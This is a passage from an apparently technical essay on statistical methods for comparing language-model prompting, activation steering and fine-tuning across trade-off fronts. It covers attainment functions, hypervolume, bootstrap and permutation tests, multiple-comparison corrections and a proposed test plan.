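López-Ibáñez and colleagues demonstrate the plot with two search algorithms, each run 25 times on the same problem, and show only differences above 20 percentage points. The second algorithm was ahead at both ends of the front, and the first was slightly ahead in the middle. They conclude that the second is preferable overall. Their conclusion is reasonable for someone whose needs could fall anywhere on the front, but a user who needs a balanced solution has a weak reason to prefer the first algorithm.

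### The link to hypervolume

A method's average hypervolume is the integral of its empirical attainment function over the region bounded by the reference point. With two objectives, this means dividing the chart into tiny squares, multiplying the area of each square by the share of runs that reach it, and adding the results.

The reason is that a run's hypervolume is the total area of the goals it reaches. If I(i, z) is 1 when run i reaches z and 0 otherwise, then

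mean HV = (1/n) Σᵢ ∫ I(i, z) dz = ∫ (1/n) Σᵢ I(i, z) dz = ∫ αₙ(z) dz

The middle step only changes the order of summation. *The Relationship Between the Covered Fraction, Completeness and Hypervolume Indicators* (Grunert da Fonseca and Fonseca, 2011) proves the general result for expected hypervolume. *Using the Empirical Attainment Function for Analyzing Single-objective Black-box Optimization Algorithms* (López-Ibáñez, Vermetten and colleagues, 2024) gives a simpler proof for a finite number of runs.

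The four steering runs have hypervolumes of 0.59, 0.5425, 0.46 and 0.64, measured from (0, 0). The areas under their 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% surfaces are 0.6625, 0.59, 0.52 and 0.46. Both lists average about 0.558, because the number of surfaces a goal lies under equals the number of runs that reach it.

Averaging hypervolume therefore discards information about which goals the runs reach. A and B both average 0.36, but A reaches its whole area every time, while B reaches an area of 0.16 every time and a further 0.40 half of the time. A difference plot shows this difference, which would not appear in the mean hypervolume however many runs were added.

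Grunert da Fonseca and Fonseca also let some goals count more than others by multiplying the attainment function by a weight before integrating. If the weights match how common each pair of requirements is among developers, the result is the chance that one new run will satisfy a randomly chosen developer. This may be the most useful single number for comparing methods, if there is evidence about what developers need.

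The attainment function needs no reference point, and rescaling an axis doesn't change it as long as the scores stay in the same order. For example, squaring target success can reverse a ranking by hypervolume, but when the goal (0.6, 0.6) becomes (0.36, 0.6), exactly the same runs reach it. Using the logarithm of perplexity instead of perplexity therefore changes how wide the regions look on the chart, but not which runs reach which goals.

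### Reaching two goals in the same run

An attainment surface can look like the front of a typical run even when no run has that front. B's 50% surface has corners at (0.9, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.9), but each run reaches only one of them. The 50% surface of the four steering runs has five corners, and no run reaches all five.

Suppose method C offers both of those settings in half of its runs and only a poor one, (0.4, 0.4), in the rest. B and C have identical attainment functions because they are equally likely to reach any given goal. However, a company that builds one vector for customers with opposite needs could use a good run of C but never B.

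*Exploring the Performance of Stochastic Multiobjective Optimisers with the Second-Order Attainment Function* (Fonseca, Grunert da Fonseca and Paquete, 2005) separates such cases by measuring the probability that a single run reaches both of two goals. For the goals (0.9, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.9), this probability is 0 for B and 0.5 for C. The paper also subtracts the probability expected if reaching one goal were independent of reaching the other, here 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The result is −0.25 for B and +0.25 for C, the lowest and highest values possible.

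In one of their experiments, the goals that a search algorithm tended to reach together were usually close on the chart, and those it reached as alternatives were farther apart. Something similar may happen with steering if some samples of training examples give a weak vector and others a strong one. A developer with only one requirement can ignore this, because the ordinary attainment function already gives the chance of meeting that requirement.

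### What counts as a run

An attainment function estimates what would happen in one more run, so its meaning depends on what changes between runs. Researchers developed it for search algorithms that make random choices, where a new run means a new random seed. Prompting, steering and fine-tuning vary for different reasons.

For fine-tuning, each run repeats the training with a different seed, which changes the adapter's starting values and the order of the examples. Learned steering vectors work the same way. A difference-of-means vector involves no random training, so repeating the calculation on the same examples gives the same vector, and each run must use a new sample of training examples.

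Prompting results vary mainly with the wording of the prompt, so a run can be either a newly written prompt or a fresh start of a prompt-search program. *SEPO* (2026) runs three independent searches for each method and benchmark. It tests each selected prompt at temperature 0, which removes random sampling from the answers, so the reported variation comes from the search.

Asking the same prompted model the same questions again with random sampling measures noise in the scores, so it does not count as a new run in this sense. An experimenter can reduce this noise by using more questions or more answers per question.

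Changing a prompt's wording can create a new setting or a new run. The tailored prompt and the fixed sentence that Yang and colleagues tested are two settings, because a developer can compare their scores and pick one. Ten tailored prompts written by a language model for the same concept from the same instructions would be ten runs, because a developer would get one of them by chance. A developer who plans to generate ten and keep the best should treat the whole procedure as one run and repeat it.

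The runs also need to vary the same things for every method. If LoRA is retrained with new seeds but always on the same 144 examples, while steering uses new examples each time, LoRA will probably look more reliable than it is. A fairer design would draw, say, ten samples of training examples. For each sample, the experimenter would build the steering vectors, train the adapters with a new seed and have a language model write new prompts from the same examples. Each run should also include any automatic choice of layer or strength, since a developer would have to repeat it.

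### Treating concepts as runs

SteerScope tests most methods on 500 concepts. If we treat each concept as a run, the 50% surface marks the goals that a method reaches for at least half of the concepts. This shows how widely the method works, but it doesn't measure reliability on any one concept.

One method could reach a goal in every run for 250 of the 500 concepts and in no run for the other 250, while a second method reaches it in half of its runs for every concept. Pooled over all runs and concepts, both methods have an attainment of 0.5. Trying again would help a developer using the second method but not one using the first. An experiment with one run per concept can't distinguish the two methods.

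In 2010, López-Ibáñez and colleagues wrote that nobody had proposed a way to summarize attainment functions across several problems. The 2024 paper by López-Ibáñez and colleagues pools results from 24 test functions with 15 runs each, but a pooled plot combines variation between functions with variation between runs. With several runs per concept, an experimenter could calculate the attainment of a few important goals separately for each concept and show the distribution of those values.

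### Existing uses and software

*HW-GPT-Bench* (Sukthanker, Zela and colleagues, 2024) was an early use of attainment surfaces with language models. It compared methods of searching for versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with both low perplexity and low energy use or delay. The researchers ran each search four times and combined the fronts with the empirical attainment function. Local search and an evolutionary algorithm generally found the better trade-offs, while random search varied more between runs. Repeating the searches took little computation because trained predictors supplied most of the scores, an advantage that steering experiments don't have. For searches with three objectives, the researchers reported hypervolume instead.

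*Multi-Objective Hierarchical Optimization with Large Language Models* (2026) used attainment plots for engineering problems, such as vehicle safety, where a language model proposes the designs to test.

Free software can calculate attainment surfaces. *Python Tool for Visualizing Variability of Pareto Fronts over Multiple Runs* (Watanabe, 2023) describes a package that draws surfaces and shaded bands for two objectives. The package treats lower scores as better by default, so users have to mark target success and quality as objectives to maximize. Another Python package, moocore, is available from PyPI and also calculates hypervolume. Its documentation, multi-objective's *Empirical Attainment Function (EAF)*, lists functions for attainment with two or three objectives and for differences between methods. Older guides may recommend CRAN's *eaf*, an R package that is now obsolete and refers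 users to moocore and to mooplot, a plotting package.

### Limits of the method

Attainment surfaces can hide settings that fail on new questions. Suppose two settings score (0.60, 0.90) and (0.70, 0.80) on the questions used for selection, where the first number is target success. Both are on the front. On new questions they score (0.60, 0.80) and (0.55, 0.75), so the first dominates the second and the surface depends only on the first. But a developer who needed a target success of 0.70 would have chosen the second setting, which scored lower on both measures on the new questions.

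Büssing, Schlager and colleagues (2026) warn in *MO-CAPO*, a paper on automatic prompt search, that a narrow band can therefore look reassuring even when some selected settings no longer belong on the front. One of their remedies is to calculate hypervolume twice, once from the settings that remain undominated on new questions and once from those that dominate no other setting. In this example, the two areas are 0.48 and 0.41. Another is to choose a setting for each possible preference using the old questions, then score it on the new ones, which is closer to what a developer does.

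Attainment surfaces are also hard to read on a page when there are more than two objectives, and SteerScope measures eleven side effects as well as target success. The attainment function works for any number of objectives, so an experimenter can list a few important goals and count the runs in which a single setting meets all of them. Alternatively, the experimenter can choose the two most important objectives, discard settings that exceed a damage limit on the other measures, and draw the surface for those two.

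The greatest obstacle is the number of runs needed. A method that reaches a goal half of the time has a 1 in 16 chance of reaching it in all of four runs. The standard error of its estimated attainment is 0.25 with four runs, 0.10 with 25 and 0.05 with 100. Computing new steering vectors from a difference of means takes little compute, but ten LoRA runs for each of 500 concepts would mean training 5,000 adapters for a single training setting.

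Even with 25 runs per method, a difference plot is quite uncertain. If two methods each have a true attainment of 0.5 at some goal, their estimates will differ by more than 20 percentage points about 12% of the time. The plot covers many goals, so a few dark patches can appear by chance, and an experimenter needs a statistical test before treating them as real differences.

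## Testing whether a difference between fronts is real

Repeating an experiment can reverse the ranking of two methods. A statistical test estimates how easily that could happen, but only for the kind of repeat it simulates, so the experimenter first has to decide what would vary between repeats.

### Sources of chance

| Source | What changes in a repeat | How to include it |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | The list of target behaviors | Resample concepts |
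| Test prompts | The instructions for each concept | Resample prompts within each concept |
| Sampled outputs | The answer to the same prompt | Generate several answers |
| Judge | The rating of the same answer | Rate again, ideally with a second judge |
| Training seed | Starting values and the order of examples | Train again |
| Training data | The examples behind a vector, adapter or written prompt | Draw new examples |

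Yang and colleagues computed the bands around their SteerScope curves by resampling the concepts with replacement 5,000 times. For each resample, they used the same list of concepts at every strength and recalculated the composite damage. They state that the bands leave out uncertainty from training seeds and from generating and judging the answers again.

This omission matters more for some methods than for others. If each concept has its own steering vector, a lucky training run raises only one concept's score, which adds to the differences between concepts and widens the band. FLAS and HyperSteer train a single network for all concepts, so an unlucky run could lower all 500 scores together, and resampling concepts would not reveal it. Resampling also would not reveal that a judge overrates one method's style.

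Yang and colleagues also measured some side effects more precisely than others, using 500 concepts for six of the eleven and only 50 for the other five. If scores vary equally across concepts in both groups, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an average) is about 3.2 times as large with 50 concepts.

Experimenters can isolate one source by holding the rest fixed. Yang and colleagues built each method from five different samples of 24 training examples, with the same training seed and no random sampling of answers, so the variation came from the choice of examples. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) varied the seed instead. Five training runs from the same steered model gave refusal rates between 0.13 and 0.16 on 100 harmful prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.011. By comparison, a new set of 100 prompts would give a standard error of about

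√(0.146 × 0.854 / 100) ≈ 0.035

so here the choice of prompts adds about three times as much uncertainty as the seed. All five runs started from the same steered model, so they do not show how much a new steering vector would change the result.

### A paired bootstrap for hypervolume

The bootstrap treats the tested concepts as a stand-in for all the concepts that the experimenter could have chosen. To compare two methods by hypervolume:

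1. Draw as many concepts as the experiment has, at random and with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Use the same draw for both methods, and average the scores of each setting over it.
3. Rebuild both fronts from these averages.
4. Calculate both hypervolumes from the same reference point and subtract one from the other.
5. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval.

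The table gives invented scores for four concepts, which average to P, S1 and S2 from the running example.

| Concept | P | S1 | S2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.6, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.9) | (0.7, 0.7) |
| B | (0.8, 1.0) | (0.6, 0.9) | (0.9, 0.8) |
| C | (0.4, 1.0) | (0.3, 0.8) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| D | (0.6, 0.9) | (0.6, 1.0) | (0.7, 0.8) |
| Average | (0.60, 0.95) | (0.50, 0.90) | (0.70, 0.70) |

Measured from (0, 0), steering's two settings cover an area of 0.59 and prompting covers 0.57, so steering leads by 0.02. If the first draw is B, C, C, D, the averages become (0.55, 0.975) for P, (0.45, 0.875) for S1 and (0.65, 0.65) for S2. Steering then covers about 0.524 and prompting about 0.536, so prompting leads by about 0.012. If the 95% interval for the difference includes 0, we can't tell from the data which method is ahead.

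Using the same draw of concepts for both methods removes the variation they share, because a concept that is hard for one is often hard for the other. Suppose each method's scores have a standard deviation of 0.4 across 50 concepts, and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.6. The standard error of the difference between their averages is 0.051 with paired draws and 0.080 with separate draws. For the same reason, two methods can differ significantly even when their individual confidence intervals overlap.

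*Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) uses paired draws to compare ways of making training data. For each draw, it averages each method's scores over several training seeds, then subtracts one method's average from another's. Every draw uses the same seeds, so the interval doesn't account for how much the results would vary with new training runs.

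A two-stage bootstrap can account for a second source of random variation. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied when reasoning models should stop thinking and answer in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*. In each of 10,000 rounds, they resampled the questions, then resampled the 16 recorded reasoning attempts for each question, and rebuilt every front. An experimenter comparing steering with fine-tuning could similarly resample concepts and training runs.

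Running more resampling rounds does not add evidence. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) makes this point about its own 10,000 rounds, which in one case resample only 45 questions. The same caution applies to SteerScope's check of different weightings, where the 99.83% figure for the tailored prompt on the smaller model has an interval from 99.83% to 99.84%. The interval is narrow because Yang and colleagues drew a million sets of weights, and it does not reflect how the figure might change with a different set of concepts.

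The bootstrap also understates uncertainty when there are few units to resample. With five training runs, it makes the standard error of an average about 11% too small.

### Why answers about one concept are not independent

If a steering vector for "baseball" is poor, it will probably fail on all ten test instructions. Those ten answers contain less information than ten answers about different concepts, and an interval that counts them as independent is too narrow. A standard approximation for the number of independent answers that would be equally informative is

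n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of answers, m is the number per concept, and ρ is the correlation between two answers about the same concept. With 500 concepts, ten answers per concept and a correlation of 0.3, the 5,000 answers provide about as much information as 1,350 independent ones. The correct interval is then about 1.9 times as wide as one that ignores the grouping.

The effect can be larger in practice. *ROM* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a method for stopping a reasoning model once it has found a solution. One test used 30 competition mathematics problems with ten answers to each. An unmodified 8-billion-parameter model got 27% right, with a margin of error of 14.3 percentage points. Treating the 300 answers as independent would have given a margin of only 5.0 points. *ROM* avoided this error by resampling problems and keeping all the answers to a problem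 together. *First-Order Steering* (2026) does the same for steered text, resampling each prompt together with all its answers.

The right unit to resample depends on the claim. An experimenter should resample concepts to estimate how a method would do on new ones. If they care only about a single behavior, such as refusal, they can resample prompts, but the result then applies only to that behavior.

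### A permutation test on hypervolume

Experimenters who have repeated the whole experiment several times can compare two methods with a permutation test. If the methods were equivalent, every way of assigning the method labels to the runs would be equally likely. The test calculates the difference in average hypervolume for each possible assignment. The p-value is the share of assignments that give a difference at least as large as the observed one, in either direction.

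The four steering runs in the attainment example had hypervolumes of 0.59, 0.5425, 0.46 and 0.64. Suppose four fine-tuning runs score 0.61, 0.63, 0.65 and 0.66, so their average is about 0.079 higher. There are 70 ways to divide the eight runs into two labeled groups of four. Fine-tuning leads by at least 0.079 in three of them, and steering does in three others. The p-value is therefore 6/70, or about 0.086, which is weak evidence of a real difference.

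With very few runs, a permutation test cannot give convincing evidence of a difference, even if every run of one method beats every run of the other. Only the observed division of runs between the methods and its mirror image are that extreme, but there are so few possible divisions that these two make up a large share of them.

| Runs per method | Divisions | Smallest p-value | Paired swaps | Smallest p-value, paired |
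|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 | 8 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 | 16 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 | 32 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.002 | 64 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 12,870 | 0.0002 | 256 | 0.008 |

The last two columns apply when the runs come in pairs, for example when each sample of training examples produces both a steering vector and an adapter. The test should then swap labels only within pairs. Pairing usually makes the estimated difference more precise, but it allows fewer arrangements of the labels, so a p-value below 0.05 requires at least six pairs.

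If every run used the same concepts, the test doesn't measure how the methods would compare on other concepts. The concept bootstrap estimates that uncertainty, so the two tests complement each other.

### The largest gap between attainment functions

Two methods can have equal hypervolume and still suit different developers. In the attainment example, method A always scores (0.6, 0.6), while method B scores (0.9, 0.4) in some runs and (0.4, 0.9) in others. Every run of either method has a hypervolume of 0.36, so a permutation test on hypervolume gives a p-value of 1 regardless of the number of runs.

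Volz, Rudolph and Naujoks (2016), in *Demonstrating the Feasibility of Automatic Game Balancing*, describe a test by Fonseca and colleagues that compares attainment functions instead. It resembles the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For attainment functions, the statistic is

D = the maximum over all goals z of |α_A(z) − α_B(z)|

where α_A(z) and α_B(z) are the shares of each method's runs that reach z. To get a p-value, the experimenter divides the runs in every possible way, as before, and recalculates the largest gap each time.

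All of A's runs reach the goal (0.5, 0.5) and none of B's do, so D is 1. With five runs of each, only two of the 252 ways to divide the ten runs into equal groups produce a gap this large, so the p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008. The test searches over all goals for each division, which accounts for the chance that some goal shows a large gap by luck. We can therefore use it to judge whether the dark patches on a difference plot are real.

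With few runs, the test gives a significant result only if the two methods are almost completely separated. If all five runs of one method reach a goal and only one of the other method's five runs does, testing that goal alone gives a p-value of 0.048. Searching over all goals can only raise that p-value. A significant result shows only that the methods differ at some goal, so the experimenter still needs the difference plot to see who would benefit from each method.

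This test also cannot distinguish method B from method C in the attainment example, because their attainment functions are identical. Volz and colleagues also mention a second version, which uses the second-order attainment function and can detect whether runs reach two goals together.

### Testing several indicators together

Another approach is to summarize each run by two or more indicators and test them jointly. Suppose one method's runs score (0.5, 0.8), (0.6, 0.7) and (0.7, 0.6) on two indicators, and another's score (0.5, 0.7), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.7, 0.5). The first indicator has the same values for both methods, and the second indicator's values overlap heavily. Yet the two indicators add up to 1.3 in every run of the first method and 1.2 in every run of the second. With enough runs, a joint test can detect this difference even if separate tests miss it.

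Wang, Hernández Castellanos and Eftimov (2020), in *On Statistical Analysis of MOEAs with Multiple Performance Indicators*, used an energy test for this purpose. It compares the average distance between runs of different methods with the average distance between runs of the same method:

E = 2 × (average distance between A and B) − (average distance within A) − (average distance within B)

One study compared four evolutionary algorithms on 16 problems, with 20 runs each. It scored each front on two indicators, hypervolume and closeness to a set of well-spread reference solutions. On one problem with five objectives, the algorithms overlapped heavily on each indicator separately, but testing both indicators together showed a significant difference between every pair of algorithms.

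The energy test detects any difference between methods, even if one only varies more than another, so it can't show which method is better. To rank the algorithms, Wang, Hernández Castellanos and Eftimov combined the indicators using the weights that separated the algorithms most clearly, and these weights differed a lot between problems. A developer would find such a ranking hard to defend, because the weights that best separate two methods may not match the developer's priorities. For prompting, steering and fine-tuning, it seems better to use the energy test only to detect a difference and then examine the fronts.

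### How often a method stays on the front

A setting is either on the Pareto front or not, but a bootstrap can show how stable that result is. In each round, the experimenter recalculates all the scores and checks which settings are undominated.

If each score in the running example has an independent standard error of 0.03, F1 stays on the pooled front about 88% of the time and usually drops off because P overtakes it on target success. S1, which P dominates, gets onto the front in about one round in eight. S3 stays there more than 99% of the time despite its poor quality, because no other setting comes close to its target success, so a stable place on the front doesn't show that a setting is useful.

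Wang, Liu and colleagues applied this check to accuracy and output length. They tested their method on five models and five sets of questions, comparing it with the unmodified model and up to nine competing methods, depending on the model. Their method was on the front in all 25 combinations of model and question set. When they resampled the problems 20,000 times, it stayed on the front in 94% to 100% of the resamples for each combination, with an average of 99.2%.

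This is strong evidence that the result doesn't depend on a few lucky problems. But in 16 of the combinations the method also produced the shortest answers, and the method with the shortest answers is on the front regardless of its accuracy. The resampling keeps the same trained detector for each model, so it doesn't test whether the result would hold after retraining.

### Multiple comparisons

Each test at the 0.05 level has a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no real difference. Comparing SteerScope's 22 other methods with the tailored prompt on target success and eleven side effects would take 264 tests. If none of the methods really differed from the prompt, about 13 tests would come out significant. Testing each strength separately would multiply the number of false alarms.

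The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, m. Holm's method is less strict but still keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/m, the second with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first failure. With p-values of 0.008, 0.020 and 0.040, the thresholds are 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so all three pass, whereas only the first would pass under Bonferroni.

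Wang, Liu and colleagues applied Holm's method across their 25 combinations, so the smallest p-value had to be at most 0.002 for any difference to count as significant. Their method was more accurate than the unmodified model in 22 combinations, but the increase was significant in only 14, and no decrease was significant. Answers were significantly shorter in all 25, so the evidence is more consistent for shorter answers than for greater accuracy.

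In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) tested a method that varies steering strength in diffusion language models, which refine a whole text at once. It gave significantly better text quality (p < 0.05) than the next-best method of its type in 22 of 28 conditions. Chance alone would produce only one or two such results, so the overall advantage is convincing, although a single p-value just under 0.05 would not be.

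Correcting for multiple comparisons can also increase the number of runs an experiment needs. With five unpaired runs per method, the p-value can be as low as 0.008, which is enough for six comparisons under Bonferroni at the 0.05 level but not for seven. Testing hypervolume reduces the number of comparisons because it compares two whole fronts at once instead of testing every pair of strengths.

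Researchers who test many measures and report any on which steering beats prompting need to correct for multiple comparisons, because each test adds a chance of a false positive. A claim of dominance, that steering is better on every measure, doesn't need this correction. Every test must succeed, so each can use the 0.05 level. However, this requirement makes a real advantage harder to detect. If each of twelve independent tests has an 80% chance of success, all twelve succeed only 7% of the time.

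### The luck of the best setting

An experimenter who tries many settings and reports the best will usually report too high a score. If 14 settings are equally good and their measured scores differ only by independent, normally distributed errors, the highest score exceeds their true score by about 1.7 standard errors on average. The excess is about 1.2 for five settings and 1.9 for 20. The score of a prompt tried once isn't inflated this way, so a steering method tested at many settings can appear better than an equally good prompt.

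The bonus shrinks as more data supports each choice. Suppose individual ratings on a scale from 0 to 2 have a standard deviation of 0.8. Choosing a separate strength for each concept from ten answers per strength would inflate the score by up to 0.43, while choosing one strength for all 500 concepts would inflate it by about 0.02. Yang and colleagues did something closer to the second for each method in SteerScope, so the optimism they acknowledge is probably small. Testing every strength on the same concepts reduces the bonus further because it makes the errors at different strengths similar.

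Guan and colleagues stopped each reasoning attempt at many points, generated 16 answers from each, and found the point with the highest accuracy. On average, accuracy there was 9.03 percentage points higher than at the end of the reasoning. When they used only four of the 16 answers at each point, the difference grew to 11.07 percentage points. The reasoning was the same, so the extra two percentage points came from picking scores that were high by chance. The difference was still shrinking as the number of answers rose from 12 to 16, so 9.03 is probably somewhat too high as well.

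Hypervolume has the same problem, because a setting that is undominated only by luck stays on the front. A concept bootstrap does not remove this bias, because it resamples data that includes the lucky scores.

Using separate data for selection and testing removes the bias introduced by selection. Raj's frozen holdout protocol does this, as does AxBench when choosing steering strengths. Guan and colleagues keep all attempts at a question in the same part of the data, because otherwise test questions would also appear in the selection data. An experimenter who wants one strength that works for new concepts should likewise split the data by concept.

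Testing only on held-out cases makes the estimates less precise. *MetroLLM-Bench* (2026), which tests language models for running transit kiosks, has 955 cases, of which 238 are held out. Intervals on the held-out cases are about twice as wide, and the individual differences there are not significant. Swapping the two parts and averaging the results recovers some precision, because every case is then used once for testing.

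A search can also give a real advantage, which should remain on separate test data. If the 14 settings truly differ, the best one may be much better than an average one. A developer who could try 14 prompts would gain from searching too, so a fair comparison needs both separate test data and equal numbers of attempts. Zhou and colleagues chose the best of 20 strengths for each condition. When they instead used one strength for all seven conditions on a model, the average target score fell by 0.2 to 1.2 percentage points with their method and by 1.4 to 9.2 with constant steering. Some of that loss reflects a real need for different strengths, and some may come from strengths that scored best by luck. Only new data could distinguish the two.

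### Significant and useful differences

With enough data, a test can detect differences too small to matter. If the standard error of a hypervolume difference is 0.004, a lead of 0.01 is significant. But when hypervolume is measured from (0, 0), that lead means the method meets only an additional 1% of the possible pairs of requirements. In a small experiment, a large and useful difference can easily fail to reach significance.

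It helps to choose the smallest useful difference before the experiment and compare the whole interval with it. If that difference is 0.03, an interval from 0.04 to 0.10 shows a useful lead, and one from 0.005 to 0.015 shows a real lead that is too small to matter. An interval from −0.02 to 0.09 is inconclusive because it includes both zero and useful differences, so reporting it as "no difference" would be a mistake.

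Confidence bands around a curve have a similar problem. Guan and colleagues note that their bands are pointwise, meaning that the 95% coverage applies to each position separately. If the errors at 14 strengths were independent, all 14 intervals would contain the true value only 49% of the time. Errors at neighboring strengths are usually similar, so the real figure is higher, but still below 95%. To get a band with 95% coverage of the whole curve, the experimenter can record the largest error along the curve in each bootstrap round, measured in standard errors, and use the 95th percentile of those maximums in place of the usual 1.96.

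### A test plan for the three families

The plan below would compare prompting, steering and fine-tuning in the running example. Its numbers are reasonable choices that a developer could adjust.

1. **Fix the question.** Use (0.40, 0.60) as the reference point, on the assumption that lower scores are useless. The largest possible hypervolume is then 0.24. Set the smallest useful difference at 0.012, or 5% of that area. In the original data, prompting leads steering by 0.020 and fine-tuning by 0.0075, so only the first lead would be useful if it proved real.

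2. **Give each family six settings.** Use six prompts ranging from a gentle suggestion to a blunt order, six steering strengths, and six scales for a trained adapter.

3. **Make eight paired runs.** In each, draw new training examples for every concept. Build the vectors, train the adapters with a new seed, and have a language model write new prompts from the same examples. Eight pairs allow a p-value of 0.008, low enough for three comparisons.

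4. **Separate selection from testing.** In each run, choose the layer, learning rate and six settings on one group of concepts. Freeze them, then score all three families on a second group with the same instructions. Count an answer as a success only if it is readable, and have people check a sample from each family.

5. **Use a pilot to choose the number of test concepts.** To show that a lead of 0.020 exceeds 0.012, the margin of error must be below 0.008. If a pilot with ten concepts has a margin of 0.03, and most of the noise comes from concepts, the full test needs about 140. That means more than 1,100 adapters for the test concepts alone, so a smaller experiment may have to settle for detecting larger differences.

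6. **Test the three pairs.** Calculate each run's hypervolume, swap labels within pairs to get p-values, and apply Holm's method. For the intervals, resample both runs and concepts, using the same draws for all three families and rebuilding every front.

7. **Look for differences that hypervolume misses.** For each pair of families, run the largest-gap test, again swapping labels within pairs and correcting for three comparisons. Report how often each setting stays on the pooled front.

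8. **Apply the decision rule.** Report a useful lead only if the corrected hypervolume test is significant and the whole interval is above 0.012. If the interval lies between −0.012 and 0.012, report that any difference is too small to matter. Otherwise, report that the experiment did not settle the comparison.
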